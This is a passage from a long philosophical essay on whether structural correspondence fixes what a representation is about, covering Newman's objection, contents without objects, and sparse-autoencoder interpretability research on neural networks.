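Newman's proof also applies to internal states. If four brain states represent any four things that match their pattern under some relation, they represent every set of four things in the universe. Shea (2013), in *Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement*, gives the example of his son's music class, where parents and children sit in a circle. If we pair each child with his or her own parent, "is to the left of" among the children corresponds to "is to the left of" among the parents. If we pair them at random, some relation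 among the parents will still correspond, though we probably have no word for it. So structural correspondence is a trivial condition unless we specify the relation in the world as well as the one among the internal states, which makes it demanding.

### Which relations count?

Newman considered a defense that specifies the relation by counting only "real" relations and excluding "fictitious" ones, whose only property is that they hold between the objects they hold between. R is fictitious, because we defined it by copying a list of pairs. But Newman showed how to find a real relation with the same pattern. Suppose we name the four objects a, α, β and γ. The relation "has a name from a different alphabet" is trivial, but it is more than a list of pairs. It holds between the first object and each of the others, and between no other pair.

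The defender could say that only important relations count. Newman answered that we cannot rank relations by importance if all we know about them is which objects they connect. We would have to treat importance as a basic quality of the world, which he thought absurd.

Carnap did something similar in the same year. He had run into the same problem in his own work, so he restricted his theory to "founded" relations, roughly those that are natural and that people can experience, and suggested treating "founded" as a basic concept of logic. Demopoulos and Friedman side with Newman, because whether people can experience a relation is hardly a matter of logic. Bueno and Meier have since revived founded relations, without Carnap's suggestion about logic, in a version of structuralism that takes pragmatic considerations into account.

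Lewis's natural properties can also be used to limit which relations count. According to *Structural Representation Again* (2013), a definition of representation that allows any relation is likely to be trivial, but one that allows only natural relations avoids Newman's objection, at least at first sight. Like reference magnetism, this reply assumes that the world has divisions of its own. It also leaves many rival interpretations. Three dots in a column match three places from north to south, but also three stones from heaviest to lightest and three people from oldest to youngest. "Heavier than" is at least as natural as "north of", so naturalness doesn't explain why the dots represent places rather than stones.

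Another restriction counts only the relations that a system uses. *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation* (2014) argues that a correspondence can help constitute content if the system can exploit it. Artiga describes a test for use. If a system uses a correspondence, tightening the correspondence should raise the system's chance of succeeding at its task, and loosening it should lower that chance.

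Some maps in the brain may fail this test. In the primary visual cortex, neighboring cells respond to neighboring points in the visual field. One explanation is that this arrangement keeps the connections between cells short, which saves energy. If that is the only reason for it, we could move some of the cells without changing their connections, and the animal would see just as well. The layout would correspond to the visual field, but the animal would not use the correspondence.

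Artiga contrasts this with a hypothesis about how the brain keeps track of which properties belong together. When someone sees a yellow circle and a green square, different cells respond to the colors and the shapes. If the cells for "yellow" and "round" fire in synchrony, the brain may treat the two properties as belonging to one object. Cells further along would then respond to a relation between vehicles, and the animal would be using that relation.

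Use does narrow down the relations, but it leaves the pattern with less to do. Shea shows this with the honeybee's dance, in which the number of waggles corresponds to the distance of nectar from the hive. He compares an orderly rule, on which the distance is 300 meters divided by the number of waggles, with a scrambled one:

| Waggles | Distance on the orderly rule | Distance on the scrambled rule |
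|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 m | 75 m |
| 2 | 150 m | 300 m |
| 3 | 100 m | 60 m |
| 4 | 75 m | 150 m |
| 5 | 60 m | 100 m |

Suppose the watching bees had always flown the scrambled distances and had usually found nectar there. On Millikan's theory, the dances would represent the scrambled distances, even though more waggles would no longer go with a shorter flight. The bees' behavior and its past success fix the content, and a correspondence between dances and distances follows from that. The orderly rule does have the advantage of covering new cases, which the scrambled list doesn't. It implies that six waggles would represent 50 meters even if no bee had ever performed that dance.

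The frog's problem also returns if use selects what a representation is about. Someone who follows the shortest line on a map usually saves both distance and time, so their success doesn't determine whether the lengths on paper represent meters or minutes.

Newman recommended admitting that we know at least one relation directly, such as two events being next to each other in space and time. The claim that the world has the structure W under *that* relation is not trivial. Russell replied that he had always assumed something like this, since he thought events we perceive could overlap with events we don't. Demopoulos and Friedman find this artificial, because Russell's original theory seemed to rule out direct knowledge of such a relation, and he allowed it only when the theory ran into difficulties.

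More basically, the appeal to direct knowledge leaves content unexplained, because anyone who knows what "next to" means can already represent a relation. It resembles Quine's advice to take our mother tongue at face value in this respect. Kleiner's *The Newman Problem of Consciousness Science* describes the philosopher Holger Lyre's attempt to fill this gap. Lyre argues that we can refer directly to some spatial and temporal relations because our sense organs encode the same relations that hold between things outside us. But if "encode" is a causal notion, Lyre's account has to say which link in the causal chain a state represents, just as accounts of the frog had to.

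### Symmetry and the tie to the world

Discussions of structure often conflate whether we can distinguish the positions in a pattern with whether anything ties those positions to particular things in the world.

Suppose a circular subway line has four stations, and its map has no labels. Each dot has two neighbors and one dot opposite, so no dot differs from the others in its place in the pattern. We can rotate the map by a quarter turn or flip it over without changing which dots are connected. A rearrangement that preserves a pattern is a symmetry, and the circle of four has eight, counting the one that moves nothing. *Chasing Individuation* (2016) cites the complex numbers i and −i and any two points of Euclidean space as famous examples of positions that their relations don't distinguish.

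Another town's subway has a central station and three branches, with one, two and three further stations. This pattern has no symmetries except the one that moves nothing, and each of its seven dots fits a description that no other dot fits, such as "the middle of the longest branch". If we know that the dots stand for this town's stations and the lines for its tracks, we can restore every label. For the circular map, the same knowledge would leave eight possible labelings.

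However, we can't tell from the branching pattern that it is a map of a subway. The dots could equally stand for seven people, with lines between those who know each other. By Newman's construction, each of the 7! = 5,040 ways of pairing any seven objects with the dots gives a different relation under which the objects have this pattern. Four objects have the pattern of the circle under only three relations, because the 24 pairings fall into groups of eight that yield the same relation. Asymmetry therefore makes it easier to tell the positions apart once we know the relation, but it doesn't help us find the relation.

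Positions can also be tied to the world without being distinguishable within the pattern. If we print a station's name beside each dot on the circular map, every dot stands for a particular station, though the pattern of lines is as symmetrical as before. *Symmetries and Paraparticles as a Motivation for Structuralism* (2010) makes the related point in a footnote that a description of a structure can leave open both which object is which and what objects there are.

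Kleiner tries to use symmetries to answer Newman. He proposes that a relation belongs to the structure of conscious experience only if experience has a matching property, such as the felt similarity of two shades of red. The property must persist through every change that preserves the relation and disappear in every change that doesn't. Defining a relation isn't enough to meet this condition, because experience must actually have the property. But Kleiner acknowledges that his test can't tell apart relations that have no symmetries. He answers that no property could match such a relation, so it can't belong to the structure of experience by itself. This is surprising, since it excludes patterns like the branching subway, whose positions are the easiest to tell apart.

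### An experiment on neural networks

*Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks* (Lässig, 2025) tests whether the connections in a neural network reveal what its neurons represent. The question is motivated by consciousness. A computer can read the same string of bits as a picture or as music, but Lässig argues that the brain state of someone seeing a red square couldn't equally well be that of someone seeing a green triangle. If experience depends only on the brain, the brain's states must determine their own content.

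Lässig defines the ambiguity of a representation, R, as the conditional entropy H(I|R), which is how uncertain we remain, on average, about the interpretation, I, once we know R. The ambiguity is zero if only one interpretation is possible, and log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, if ten are still equally likely.

The networks classify images of handwritten digits from the public MNIST collection. Each has 784 input neurons, one for each pixel, then two middle layers of 50 neurons and an output layer of ten neurons, one for each digit. Lässig created 1,000 networks of each of three kinds: untrained, trained in the standard way, and trained with dropout, which randomly switches off some neurons during training (here 20 percent of those in the middle layers).

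The main test asks which digit each output neuron stands for:

1. Shuffle the ten output neurons, so that their order gives nothing away.
2. For each pair of neurons, calculate how similar their incoming connections are. This gives a ten-by-ten table of similarities.
3. Average the tables of five other networks whose neurons have known labels, to get a reference table.
4. Try all 3,628,800 orders of the shuffled neurons, and choose the one whose table is closest to the reference.

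Lässig ran this test on ten networks of each kind. In another test, a separate neural network learned to predict how far an input neuron's pixel was from the center of the image, again from similarities between connections. An R² of 1 means these predictions are perfect, and 0 means they are no better than always guessing the average.

| Training | Output neurons matched to the right digit | R² for distance from the center |
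|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | about 0 |
| Standard | 38% | 0.844 |
| Dropout | 100% | 0.695 |

Guessing would correctly match 10 percent of the output neurons. The two kinds of trained network classified digits almost equally well, so a network can classify digits well even when the similarities among its output neurons do little to identify them.

Lässig concludes that in the dropout networks the relational structure "completely determines what each neuron represents". But the main test measures whether we can tell the positions in a pattern apart. When Lässig used only two output neurons, the method did no better than chance, because two neurons have only one similarity, which is the same in either order. With more neurons, the pattern has fewer near-symmetries, and accuracy rises from chance to ten times chance. The result also requires different networks to develop similar patterns, because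 otherwise the reference table would be useless.

The link between neurons and digits comes from the reference networks, whose labels Lässig already knew, so the experiment doesn't show that the pattern establishes it. If the label on the reference table had been "apple" instead of "3", the method would have found an apple neuron in every dropout network, with the same perfect score. Similarly, if someone invented ten symbols that resembled one another in the same ways the digits do, a network trained on them could have the same table of similarities, and the method would identify its neurons as standing for digits.

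Lässig anticipates the objection that the decoding method supplies the interpretation from outside, and replies that the method discovers structure in the networks rather than imposing it. The method does discover the structure, but the objection concerns what that structure represents. Lässig also acknowledges measuring H(I|R, C) rather than H(I|R), where C is the context, including the kind of data and what the decoder is looking for. In the subway example, C includes the fact that the map shows this town's stations.

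Lässig considers this a practical limitation, partly because a decoder could tell with 99.8 percent accuracy whether a dropout network had learned digits or items of clothing. A decoder trained on enough different networks might then infer the context. But the decoder that distinguished digits from clothing had also learned from labeled examples, and it had only two options. A universal decoder would need labels too, and without them Newman's objection would apply to the whole collection of networks.

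The test on input neurons also doesn't show that the connections distinguish left from right. It tests how well a pixel's distance from the center of the image can be predicted, and that distance is the same for a pixel at the left edge and its mirror image at the right edge.

A rich pattern can still help once something else restricts which relations count. Three dots in a column match countless natural series, while the similarities among ten digits, or among hundreds of pixels, may match very few natural relations in the world. An opponent of premise 3 who already relies on naturalness or use can therefore argue that more complex systems leave fewer rival interpretations. But some rivals have exactly the same pattern under the same natural relation. For example, the points in a scene are the same distances apart as the points one centimeter to their left, so we have to ask which set of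 points the light came from to choose between them.

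## Contents that may not need a division into objects

Natural divisions, causes, functions and structure might each have selected one scheme over its rivals, so they bore on premise 3. An opponent of the main argument can also attack premise 1, that every statement of what a system represents names items under some scheme. If a state can represent something without dividing the world into objects, there may be no scheme to choose. Philosophers have proposed at least six kinds of content that might not need such a division.

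A content can lack objects even if we have to mention objects to say what it is. A newborn's experience of warmth may have no objects in it, though a nurse who describes it will mention a blanket. A content can also involve an object that the sentence expressing it doesn't mention. Someone in Cork who says "It's raining" on the phone may be saying something about Cork. To refute premise 1, an opponent needs a content that we can state without using any scheme. A content without objects might still count against the strong reading, on which nothing is represented apart from a scheme, even if our statement of it mentions objects.

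### Logical notions

A permutation can make "cat" refer to cherries, but it leaves "everything" and "is identical to" as they were. In *What are Logical Notions?* (1986), Tarski proposes to define logical notions as those that every permutation leaves unchanged. He builds on Felix Klein's method of classifying geometries by the changes their properties survive. The properties studied in Euclidean geometry stay the same if we enlarge or shrink every figure evenly, so none of them distinguishes a centimeter from a yard. Those studied in affine geometry also survive uneven stretching, and none of them distinguishes one triangle from another. Fewer notions survive as we allow more changes, and Tarski extends the method by allowing every permutation.

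In a town that contains only a station, a river and a bakery, a predicate such as "is wet" might apply to any of 2³ = 8 sets of objects. Only the empty set and the set of all three objects stay the same under every permutation of the objects. There are nine ordered pairs of objects, so there are 2⁹ = 512 possible two-place relations. Permutations can turn any pair of different objects into any other such pair, and any object paired with itself into any other object paired with itself. A relation that every permutation leaves unchanged must therefore include all or none of the first kind of pair, and all or none of the second. Only four relations meet this condition: identity, difference, the relation that everything has to everything, and the relation that nothing has to anything.

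Sher argues in *The model-theoretic argument* that Putnam's argument from permutations is at most partly correct, because permutations don't change what "is identical to" or "has three members" stands for. "There are exactly three things" seems to be a content that nobody can reinterpret.

But the atomist accepts this sentence and the mereologist rejects it. It passes Tarski's test only because a permutation never changes the number of objects, so the test can't detect that the number depends on a scheme. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Constants* makes a related point about a foreigner who understands only the logical words in an English paragraph. He can tell from "every" and "a few" that the paragraph is about discrete, countable objects.

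Logicians have other reasons to want a stricter test. McGee invented "wombat disjunction", which passes Tarski's test but means "or" if there are wombats among the objects under discussion and "and" if there aren't. We can exclude it by also comparing different collections of the same size, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Logical Constants* explain, a word that passes this stricter test could still change meaning with the number of objects. Solomon Feferman's test of 1999 excludes identity and the number words, and keeps "not", "and", "or", "some" and "every". "Some" and "every" still need things to range over. With the other three alone, we can state that either p or not p, which is true however anyone divides the world, but only because it rules out no possibility.

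### Sentences without parts

The words of a sentence can be permuted only if it has more than one. In the opening chapter of *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagines people who use "Red" only as a complete sentence. They learn it much as we learn "Ouch". Other people approve when the learner says "Red" while looking at something red, and disapprove when the learner says it while looking at something else.

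Quine defines the stimulus meaning of the sentence "Gavagai" as the stimulations of a speaker's sense organs that would prompt the speaker to agree with it, together with those that would prompt disagreement. If all speakers would give the same verdict under the same stimulation, "Gavagai" is an observation sentence. Its stimulus meaning belongs to the sentence as a whole, so we can state it without deciding whether "gavagai" refers to rabbits or rabbit stages.

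Any statement we get this way still depends on a conceptual scheme, and Quine never thought otherwise. He describes stimulations in terms of retinas, nerve endings and light, and holds that no inquiry is possible without such a scheme.

One of his own examples raises a more serious difficulty. Several people look at a tile from different parts of a room and all call it square, though its image has a different shape on each person's retina. We could say that these images have in common that they all come from a square tile, but that explanation refers to an object again. We could instead group together whatever stimulations prompt people to say "Square". Then someone who says it of an oblong tile seen at an odd angle hasn't made a mistake, because that stimulation belongs to the group too. This is the same disjunction problem that causal theories faced in the case of the frog.

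### Sets of possible worlds

Lewis and Robert Stalnaker both used sets of possible worlds as contents. Unlike infons, these sets have no places for objects. For example, someone who learns that the first of two tossed coins landed heads can rule out two of the four possibilities, and what she learns is the set of the two that remain.

To have such contents, however, we need a definite range of possibilities to choose from, and that range may depend on which individuals there are. Suppose there are two particles, each in the left or the right half of a box. If the particles are distinct individuals, there are four possibilities:

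1. Both are on the left.
2. Both are on the right.
3. The first is on the left and the second is on the right.
4. The second is on the left and the first is on the right.

If the particles aren't distinct individuals, the last two possibilities are the same, which leaves three. This can affect predictions. If all the possibilities are equally likely, the chance that both particles are on the left is 1/4 when there are four possibilities and 1/3 when there are three.

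So a theorist who replaces objects with possible worlds may still have to decide what the objects are. But nature may determine the answer. In 1924, Satyendra Nath Bose derived the correct law for the radiation of hot bodies by counting photons in the second way. If nature determines which possibilities there are, a set of them can be a content however anyone divides the world, even though nobody can say which set it is without choosing a division.

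### Placing features

"It is raining" has a grammatical subject, but "it" doesn't seem to refer to anything. The philosopher P. F. Strawson thought that such sentences only place a feature. *Content, Embodiment and Objectivity* (Cussins, 1992) gives "jam here" as another example. To count jam, we first need a unit, such as a pot. Strawson also describes a game in which children say "cat" whenever they notice a cat or signs of one. They can play it without knowing whether today's cat is the same one as yesterday's.

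Cussins also imagines a simple sea creature that can detect only whether the water in front of it or behind it is warm, cold, bubbly or clear, so it has eight possible reports. "In front" gets its significance from the creature's ability to swim forward, and doesn't identify a place that the creature could leave and find again.

The frog's state might likewise only place a feature, with "fly" working like "rain". "Fly", "fly stage" and "undetached part of a fly" differ over what counts as one thing and when it is the same thing again. If the state only places a feature, it doesn't settle these questions, and a report that settles them attributes too much to the frog. We then don't have to choose among these three descriptions, which looked most like differences of notation. We still have to choose between "food" and "something small, dark and moving", because a moving lead pellet fits the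 second description but not the first.

Cussins rejects the objection that "It's raining" involves an object, namely the place where it has to be raining for the sentence to be true. He replies that this interpretation treats the place as a subject and raining as its property, which is more than the sea creature needs. For a speaker who only places features, "wet here and not wet here" isn't a contradiction, because a contradiction requires a region with boundaries, and "here" indicates a vague area that may be wet in some parts and dry in others.

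Gareth Evans, a British philosopher, proposed a test for whether speakers do more than place features. Suppose that several brown rabbits sit so close together that their white tails form a patch as large as a rabbit. If "white rabbit" only means that white and rabbit overlap, speakers should accept it here. If they reject it, they are paying attention to the boundaries of a single animal, which is a reason to think they are talking about objects.

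Cussins accepts that sentences which only place features have no truth conditions. They have assent conditions, the circumstances in which the creature would accept them. This is a serious problem on Egan's definition, because a state has content only if some condition would make it accurate. If the sea creature swims toward warmth and meets cold water, we want to say it was mistaken, but then there must be some stretch of water it was mistaken about. If it can't be mistaken, it is unclear why its state is a representation and not just a trigger for swimming.

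Even if Cussins can answer this, features are also a way of dividing the world. Another sea creature might have a single state for water that is either warm or bubbly. Placing features may not require objects, but anyone who reports what the creature represents still uses some way of dividing the world.

### "Here", "now" and "I"

John Perry once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, trying to find the shopper with the torn sack, before he realized that he was the shopper. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he changed his behavior because of a new belief, which he would express as "I am making a mess". He argued in 1979 that no description of himself could replace the word "I", because he might not realize that the description applied to him.

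Lewis gave a more extreme example in the same year. Two gods know exactly which possible world they live in. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, while the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which one he is. Lewis concluded that each god has yet to ascribe a certain property to himself, even though he has no further fact about the world to learn. We can represent the content of such a self-ascription as a set of possible worlds, each with an individual and a time marked as its center.

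This might be an exception because the thinker doesn't have to pick himself out as one object among others. Perry later imagined people who live in Z-land and never think about anywhere else. When they believe that it is raining, their belief is about Z-land because they are there. Similarly, the frog's state can concern what is in front of that frog without any part of the state standing for the frog.

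Stating the content still requires picking out an individual, because a center is an individual at a time. We could choose the frog as the center or a brief temporal stage of the frog, and Lewis used stages of people to explain beliefs about what time it is. The rest of the content also still depends on how we divide the world, since Perry's belief that he has a torn sack requires a division that includes sacks.

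### Starting from experience

Philosophers since Frege have usually started by explaining thoughts as things that can be true or false, and then applied the same standard to how experience represents the world. Cussins tries to reverse this order by starting with experience that doesn't yet distinguish a subject from a world of objects, and explaining how thoughts about objects could develop from it.

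Cussins needs non-conceptual content, which a creature can have without possessing the concepts that we would use to state it. He takes the idea from Evans. When someone sees a coffee mug on a table, part of seeing it as being *there* is knowing how to reach for it, grip it and follow it if it moves. People can have such knowledge without being able to put it into words. Most of us know how to raise our left hand to a point a few inches above our right ear, but would struggle to describe the movement. Cussins suggests that a theorist can specify the content of experience by describing these abilities. The abilities don't determine whether there is a mug on the table, so he can accept that the truth of a thought about the mug depends on the mug and not on the thinker's skills.

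Evans doubted that this alone was enough for representation. He held that anyone who can think that John is happy and that Harry is friendly must also be able to think that John is friendly. A creature that knows only how to respond to the mug as it appears now can't separate the mug from its appearance in this way. For Evans, its experience provides input for a thinker with concepts but doesn't yet present an object.

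Cussins agrees that a few such abilities don't present an object, but he thinks that objectivity can be built up from abilities. He compares animals by the range of places from which they can find their way to a goal. The least capable animal can reach the goal only when the goal is in sight. A better navigator can use landmarks to reach it from farther away, and the best can reach it from anywhere in the territory. The less this ability depends on where the animal is, the more reason we have to say that the animal represents a place that is independent of its point of view.

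This is a plausible account of how a creature might come to represent objects. It is less helpful about the start of the process, when it is hard to say what the animal represents beyond what it can do. We also mention mugs and hands when we state the content. Quine noticed that people do the same with sensations, describing a smell by comparing it to something like rotten eggs.

### Registration

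The computer scientist and philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith reached a similar position after failing to find a theory of representation that didn't depend on a theory of what there is. He describes the failure in a 2002 reply to Daniel Dennett, part of which Corazzon reprints in *Brian Cantwell Smith On the Origins of Objects*. In the 1980s, Smith was trying to classify symbols, icons, models and other representations by how they correspond to what they represent. He could settle which items were objects, properties or relations only by decree, and small changes in these decisions led to very different classifications.

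In *On the Origin of Objects* (1996), Smith calls the basic activity "registration". Toribio (1999), in *Extruding Intentionality from the Metaphysical Flux*, quotes his explanation that to register is to "parse, make sense of as, find there to be, structure". For Smith, a system registers a world that isn't yet divided into objects, and treating part of that world as an object is an achievement.

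Smith illustrates this with a sunflower. An ordinary sunflower follows the sun because the light affects it continuously. An imaginary "super-sunflower" keeps turning while the sun is hidden, so that it faces the right way when the sun comes back. To do this, it has to stay coordinated with something that no longer affects it, and it can get this wrong. Smith thinks the separation of subject from object begins here.

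Ross (2023), in *A flexible, sloppy blob?*, explains why Smith thinks registration is useful only in certain worlds. There would be no point in singling anything out if the world were like a set of rigid, interlocking gears, where every change immediately affects everything else, or if it had no such connections at all. Our world is in between. In Ross's example, a pizzeria in Cork raises its prices, which affects the nearby fast-food market, barely affects clothes prices in Dublin, and doesn't affect prices in Cape Town. Investors therefore have a reason to distinguish pizza from clothes and Cork from Cape Town. Such facts make some divisions more useful than others, but usefulness depends on what the system is trying to do.

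### Individuals in physics

Smith argues that physics contains no individuals, in reply to the objection that physics specifies what objects there are before anyone registers them. By "individual" he means anything unified enough to count as one, including properties and relations as well as tables. In his view, physical theory describes fields that vary from place to place, and physicists refer to objects only because this helps them calculate. Ross points out that the argument is meant to apply to classical physics too, so it doesn't depend on the peculiar behavior of quantum particles.

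Smith suspects the same is true of other sciences. When an amoeba splits, he says, biology doesn't settle whether one amoeba has died and two have been born, or whether the original has survived alongside a new one. He owns a redwood in California with large shoots around its base, some fifty feet high, and he thinks science doesn't determine how many trees there are.

The amoeba doesn't support his conclusion very well. A biologist measuring how fast a colony grows doesn't need to know which amoeba is the original, but does need to count two where there used to be one. The redwood is a better example, because botanists sometimes count stems and sometimes genetically distinct plants, and neither count is wrong.

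Ross notes that a philosopher can always redefine "object" to include fields, though he thinks this begs the question of whether physics supports traditional metaphysics. Premise 1, however, doesn't require objects in any traditional sense. Physicists describe a field by naming a quantity, such as electric field strength, and giving its value at each point. On Smith's broad definition, the quantity is also an individual, so he has to treat it as part of the physicists' apparatus, which makes it hard to say what the equations describe.

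### The inscription error

If systems register the world in their own ways, a theorist can easily mistake one way for another. Smith calls this an inscription error, in which theorists impose on a system their own assumptions about what exists, then treat those assumptions as discoveries about the system. He later preferred the term "pre-emptive registration".

Ross compares two kinds of face-recognition software. One program might form its own concept of a face from patterns of color, contrast and shadow. In another, the designers might build in constraints that make it pick out faces. People would say that both programs respond to faces, but in the second case only the users have the concept. Toribio's example is AM, a mathematics program that impressed people with its success in the early days of AI. Its creator, Douglas Lenat, later admitted that much of that success came from mathematical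 knowledge already implicit in LISP, the programming language he used.

A biologist could make the same error with the frog by sorting stimuli into flies and everything else, finding that a state in the frog responds to the flies, and concluding that the frog has a category for flies. The biologist would have discovered a real correlation, but the category would come from how the biologist sorted the stimuli.

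Attributing the biologist's category to the frog is an error only if there is a fact about what the frog represents apart from the biologist's scheme. Smith's warning against this error therefore counts against any version of the strong reading that makes content relative to the theorist, but it is compatible with a version that makes content relative to the system's own way of registering the world.

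### Does Smith's account rely on a prior division?

Smith adopts the Principle of Irreduction, which forbids a theorist to privilege any assumption from the start. Since he therefore can't begin with a subject and an object, he writes of an "s-region" and an "o-region", parts of an undivided world that will later become a subject and an object. Toribio objects that this only renames the division between subject and object.

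Toribio also compares Smith's account with dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how systems change over time. In his account, objects emerge from the interaction between the regions, much as a swinging pendulum settles to rest. But to describe how the pendulum settles, we first have to choose what to measure, such as its angle and speed. Toribio argues that Smith likewise needs to fix some dimensions before any object can emerge, which his own rule forbids. She acknowledges that he at least tries to explain where his assumptions come from and what their drawbacks are.

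Smith could reply that the regions belong to his description of registration and not to the world he describes. That would be a reasonable defense of registration, but he would be conceding the weak reading, on which every statement of content uses some scheme. He would also still need to explain when a registration is accurate. Ross complains that Smith gives no details of a semantics, and without one it is hard to show that registration has content before there are objects.

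In *God, Approximately* (2009), Smith insists that there is only one world, which people register in partly different ways that can't be fully translated into one another.

The table includes registration alongside the six proposed exceptions. Only logical contents are exceptions to the weak reading, and only when they rule nothing out. Most of the others, if they survive scrutiny, count against the strong reading.

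| Proposed exception | Does the content have objects in it? | Can we state it without mentioning objects? | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical notions | Not with "not", "and" and "or" alone, but number words presuppose objects | Yes, with "not", "and" and "or" alone | An exception to the weak reading, but only for contents that exclude nothing |
| Observation sentences | No | No, we mention sense organs and light | An exception to the strong reading, if we can group stimulations in a way that allows for error |
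| Sets of possible worlds | No | Usually not | An exception to the strong reading, if nature determines which possibilities there are |
| Placing features | No, unless a place counts as an object | Yes, but we still use a division into features | An exception to the middle reading for rivals that differ only over what counts as one thing |
| Self-location | A center, which the thinker need not represent | The thinker can, with "I", "here" or "now" | No exception by itself |
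| Experience | No, at its simplest | No, we mention mugs and hands | An exception to the strong reading, if a state can have content without truth conditions |
| Registration | No, at first | No, Smith mentions regions | An exception to the strong reading, if a system can register the world wrongly before it has any scheme |

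## Reading concepts from the inside of a neural network

Researchers can record every internal state of an artificial neural network, which nobody can do for a frog's brain, and they can replay those states and change any part of them. If looking inside a system can ever show how it divides the world, it should do so here. But researchers can still commit an inscription error, because they usually start from their own concepts and search the network for something that matches them.

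### Activation vectors and features

A neural network calculates in layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights learned during training and adds up the results. After one more simple step, it passes a new list to the next layer. The numbers in this new list are the activations of the layer's neurons, and the whole list is an activation vector. A language model produces one such vector at each layer for every word, or part of a word, that it reads. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) studied vectors of 768 numbers from Pythia-160M, a small language model.

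The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines interpretability as the effort to understand what models learn and why they behave as they do. Early researchers had some success with single neurons, finding some that detected edges in images and others that tracked quotation marks and brackets in text.

Researchers call the things they look for "features". Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that the word sometimes means a part of the network and sometimes a property of the input, such as positive sentiment. The part of the network is a vehicle, and positive sentiment is a content. Even among people who use "feature" for vehicles, there are several views about which vehicles to count:

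| Proposed unit | What it is | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | One number in the activation vector | Many neurons respond to several unrelated things |
| Direction | A weighted sum of the numbers in the vector | There are infinitely many directions |
| Dictionary element | A direction from a list that a program called a sparse autoencoder has learned | Different autoencoders learn different lists |
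| Circuit component | A neuron, connection or larger part that does one job in a subnetwork | Several subnetworks may be able to do the whole task |

### Height and width, or sum and difference

Suppose a network processes pictures of rectangles, and one of its layers has two neurons. When the rectangle is 5 centimeters high and 3 wide, the layer's activation vector is (5, 3). It seems obvious that this layer represents height and width.

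But, as with the shape and appearance scores of a face, we could instead use the sum, 8, and the difference, 2. From these we can recover the height, (8 + 2) / 2 = 5, and the width, (8 − 2) / 2 = 3, so both pairs of numbers contain the same information. If we draw the vector as a point on a sheet of paper, height and width correspond to axes parallel to the edges, and the sum and difference correspond to axes turned by 45 degrees. Someone who chooses the first pair of axes will say that the network has concepts of height and width, while someone who chooses the second will say that it has concepts of overall size and of being taller than wide.

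The network's later computation may not show whether it represents height and width or their sum and difference. Suppose it calculates the rectangle's area. It could multiply height by width, 5 × 3 = 15, or subtract the square of the difference from the square of the sum and divide by four, (64 − 4) / 4 = 15. Both formulas give the same area for every rectangle, so the output doesn't show which one the network uses. We could look at the later layers to find out, but we would have to choose axes for those layers too.

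The choice of pictures may favor one pair of axes. If the pictures show only thin sticks, some upright and some lying flat, the network's vectors look like (5, 0) and (0, 3). Each stick then takes one nonzero number to describe by height and width, but two by sum and difference. If the pictures show only squares, a vector such as (4, 4) takes two nonzero numbers as height and width but only one as sum and difference, because the difference is zero. So the data gives a researcher who prefers descriptions with many zeros a reason to choose one pair of axes over the other.

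### Learning a dictionary

Sparse autoencoders apply this preference on a large scale. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns a long list of directions, called a dictionary, and approximates each activation vector x as a weighted sum of them:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₘdₘ

Here d₁ to dₘ are the dictionary elements, and nearly all the coefficients a₁ to aₘ are zero for any given vector. Training adjusts the dictionary so that the approximation is close but uses few elements at a time. The dictionary usually has many more elements than the vector has entries, which allows for the network having many more features than neurons.

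A longer dictionary creates a new ambiguity. Suppose the dictionary for rectangles contains "height" (1, 0), "width" (0, 1) and "size" (1, 1). We can then write the vector (5, 3) as 5 × height + 3 × width, or as 3 × size + 2 × height. Both expressions are exact and use two elements.

*Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) gives a classical condition that rules this out. The spark of a dictionary is the size of the smallest set of elements in which one is a weighted sum of the others. If the spark is greater than 2m, no vector has two different exact descriptions that use m elements or fewer. The rectangle dictionary has a spark of 3, because size is height plus width. The condition therefore guarantees that descriptions using one element are unique, but it doesn't guarantee this for descriptions using two.

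### Do different runs find the same features?

Some researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders would find the features that a network really uses. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only their random starting weights. They paired the elements of two dictionaries to make the pairs as similar as possible overall. They counted an element as shared if it had the same close partner in both the encoder, which computes the coefficients, and the decoder, which rebuilds the vector.

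Only 42 percent of the elements were shared for Pythia-160M, with about 32,000 elements in each dictionary, and 30 percent for the larger language model Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000. Even when Paulo and Belrose compared nine autoencoders trained on Pythia, about 35 percent of the elements in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the other eight. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, although an older type of autoencoder gave more stable results.

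The unshared elements weren't all noise. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and that description predicted quite well when the element would be active. Its partner in the other dictionary responded to something unrelated. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing the space of activations, not a complete list of the features a model uses.

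The elements a dictionary contains depend on its size as well as on chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared eight dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2 Small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 elements. They inserted elements from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Some improved the approximation by adding something the smaller dictionary had missed, such as an element for the phrase "make sure". Others made it worse because they duplicated elements already there.

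Larger dictionaries also contained combinations. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a network that represents three colors and three shapes. A small dictionary with six elements can have one for each color and one for each shape, so describing a blue square takes two elements. A dictionary with nine elements can have one for each combination, so describing a blue square takes only one. The preference for using few elements therefore favors "blue square" over "blue" and "square" once the dictionary is large enough.

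They looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the elements of a dictionary instead of on activations. An element for Albert Einstein broke down into elements for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. When a language model was given only descriptions of the parts, it picked the original element out of five options 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

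This shows that a dictionary's elements are often not the simplest available, but not that the simplest elements are the right ones. A network trained to stop at blue squares, but not at other blue things or other squares, may well use "blue square" as a unit. The second autoencoder also accounted for only about 55 percent of the variation among the elements it broke down, so "Einstein" may include something those parts leave out.

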